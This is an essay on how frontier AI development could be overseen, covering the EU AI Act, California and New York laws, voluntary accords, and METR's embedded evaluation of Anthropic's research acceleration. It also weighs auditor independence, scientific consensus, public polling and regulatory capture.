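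An AI regulator would be under more pressure to delegate than the FAA was, because it would start without the FAA's decades of experience or its numerical standard for catastrophic failures. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve individually the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and penalised managers who interfere with them. An AI law could copy both rules. Boeing made MCAS more powerful after its first review, so the law could also require a new review whenever a developer does the same to a model to a substantial degree.

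### What the law requires now

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ basic calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will, so the Commission may hear about a model before training ends. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but these duties mainly apply once it puts the model on the European market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to run its own evaluations, ask developers to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine those that refuse.

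Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories promise to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. They also promise, with some exceptions, to have independent evaluators examine a model before release. The code comes closer than any other rule in force to requiring assurance before development, but the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable.

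California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure and doesn't require an audit. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

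New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that replaced most of the text with wording modelled on California's. Like California's law, the act now relies on disclosure, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also requires published plans and reports, and adds an independent audit.

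The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is voluntary. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The companies promise to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that monitoring, work with an independent outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The accord doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company can therefore choose both its auditor and the test.

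None of these laws requires a developer to get approval before training a model, and neither does the code or the accord. The Sanders-Casar bill would require approval before deployment, and Amodei would let regulators block a training run. Aguirre (2026) went further in *Statement*, asking every country, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, to license AI systems both before development and before release.

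### Embedded evaluators

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR "employee-like access" to its systems. Anthropic had explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators would instead see that information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wants them to have expertise in frontier models and no shares in the company they evaluate.

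Anthropic has given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can insist on narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

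Most evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's account of chemical and biological risks, is in that tier. NDTV also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that experts worry that evaluators may not be independent because the companies choose them.

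In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) considers Amodei's comparison with banking supervision badly misleading, because a bank can't ask a government supervisor to leave, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR says some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, though he can't show that the foundation meant the money for METR.

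METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, but it acknowledges that AI companies give it free access to their models, which it uses in its research. It could therefore lose this access if it published a critical report. Gyges is right that METR doesn't supervise AI companies the way regulators supervise banks. His stronger claim, that METR is not meaningfully independent, fits less well with what METR has published.

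### What METR found at Anthropic

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that risks from automated AI research were low and concluded that the company had not adequately supported it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

A second review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covers a different subject and is based only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or removed any passage, but did neither.

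METR's largest review took about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and began before the embedding arrangement. The team wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the report at length on the evidence the team drew on, including test scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information altogether.

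METR estimated that the latest rate of progress was roughly double the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI. It was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, but it ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. METR found no significant bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year, though it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as more information arrived.

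The public can check little of this. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group Says* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

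That is a fair reason not to publish the details, but it doesn't justify withholding them from a regulator. thezvi endorses a suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic. Bank supervisors and intelligence committees already read secret material on the public's behalf. A second set of experts with access to the full report could test METR's reasoning without making the report public.

### A threshold with two readings

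The review also shows how much can depend on who judges. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets this threshold when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason.

In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the company exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR said the public report had understated the acceleration overall. METR's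 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review or see the unredacted report, thought it already had. Constantin reported that by the end of the month Anthropic had also said it had met the threshold.

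METR's main measurement of the acceleration was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Because that interval includes two, the evidence would not be enough for Anthropic to show that the acceleration was below two, or for a critic to show that it was above two. The outcome depended on who bore the burden of proof, and Anthropic's policy left that decision to Anthropic. METR could disagree publicly, but it had no power to make Anthropic act.

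### Who hires the auditor

The usual remedy for a dependent auditor is to change who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a test of this remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and many auditors falsely reported readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly selected group of factories, auditors were instead assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other people repeated some of their measurements.

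Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer expect a favourable report.

AI companies could likewise pay into a fund that a public body used to pay the evaluators it assigned. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organisations can assess a frontier model. Repeating measurements would also be harder, since a pollution reading takes an afternoon and METR's review took 11 weeks. But the public body could choose the evaluator, guarantee its access for a fixed period, and have a second team repeat the most important parts of the evaluation.

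### Broad scientific consensus

The Statement on Superintelligence would leave part of the decision to scientists. One way to measure their consensus is to survey them, with a pass mark set in advance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey of this kind, covering 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. These responses are far from a consensus that superintelligence would be either safe or disastrous.

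The wording mattered even more for forecasts. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. A survey to lift a ban would therefore need its questions fixed before anyone saw even a draft of the answers. It should also ask for a probability, because two scientists who both see a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe might give opposite answers to the question "Would it be safe?"

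The result also depends on whom the organisers ask and how they weight the answers. Suppose 80 per cent of 1,000 scientists who build AI think a project is safe, compared with 20 per cent of 200 who study AI's dangers. Overall, 70 per cent think it is safe, but the figure falls to 50 per cent if the organisers give the two groups equal weight. The builders know more about the system but have more to gain from it, and those who study the dangers may have chosen their field because they were already worried.

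An expert panel could weigh the evidence instead of counting opinions, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. A UN-backed scientific panel on AI already exists, and Aguirre notes its warning in September that current safeguards were "unravelling". But governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, and a similar procedure would let a single government block the verdict because it was racing ahead or trying to hold back a rival. Scientists would also need access to the evidence. For example, they could hardly reach a well-founded consensus about Anthropic from the public version of METR's report.

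### Strong public buy-in

In the Future of Life Institute's poll of American adults, 64 per cent sided with the Statement. That figure combines people who would wait for proof that superintelligence was safe and controllable with people who never wanted it. Enough evidence of safety might persuade the first group to accept superintelligence, but no such evidence would satisfy the second. The poll therefore shows strong opposition now, but not how much opposition would remain if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe.

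Small changes in a poll question's wording can greatly change the answers. In an American experiment that Donald Rugg reported in 1941, 62 per cent of people said the country should not "allow" public speeches against democracy, but only 46 per cent said it should "forbid" them. A question about prohibiting superintelligence might likewise get less support than one about not allowing it. Pollsters could reduce the problem by asking several versions and publishing them all. At least one version should mention what people might lose by waiting, such as earlier medical treatments, and what they might lose by going ahead.

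Companies can also try to produce buy-in through advertising, and opponents can campaign too. In the exchange that thezvi reproduces, Daniel Kokotajlo remembers hearing people at OpenAI say that the company had to "sell the public on AGI", or the public would not let the company build it. A legislative vote has some advantages over a poll, because representatives can question witnesses, read secret evidence and attach conditions to their approval, and they have to defend their decision at the next election.

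Neither method settles which public has to agree. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, and a loss of control would affect everyone else too. Requiring agreement from every country would give each one a veto. A treaty that took effect once a fixed number of countries ratified it would be more practical, though many people would still bear a risk they had not accepted.

### Regulatory capture and the advantage to large companies

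A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competition. There is some reason to worry about capture in AI, since OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for regulation and supply much of the expertise a regulator would need. A law that required years of safety records could protect them from new competitors.

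Fixed costs have a similar effect even if nobody intends it. If meeting a rule costs $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.04 per cent of it on compliance. One with revenue of $100 million spends 20 per cent and may give up.

California partly avoids favouring incumbents by imposing its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But danger depends on what a system can do, and a company with little revenue but rich investors might build a very capable one. A better rule would exempt systems that are clearly well below the frontier and make review cheaper for small developers, for instance by funding it with a levy on large ones. Incumbents would keep some advantage, but a government that regards extinction as a real possibility may reasonably accept that, as governments accept that few companies can build nuclear reactors.

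Regulatory capture is a stronger objection, because it could defeat the purpose of having a judge. But removing the regulator wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, since the developer would then decide alone. Legislators can make capture harder by making senior officials wait several years before joining companies they regulated, letting outsiders challenge approvals in court, and separating regulation of the industry from its promotion. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave its safety work to a separate agency. An AI regulator that answered to officials whose job was to win a race with China would face the same conflict.

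Dean Ball fears that whoever decides would have too much power. In Thezvi's summary, he argues that preventing superintelligence worldwide would require a global organisation with "essentially unchecked power". Even a national regulator with the power to stop any training run could punish a company for its politics or reserve the best systems for the government. Courts and fixed criteria would limit this, as would dividing the decision so that a legislature set only the acceptable level of risk and the regulator decided only whether each company met it. The criteria would have to be definite enough for a court to tell whether the regulator had applied them honestly, and no government has yet written such criteria for superintelligence.
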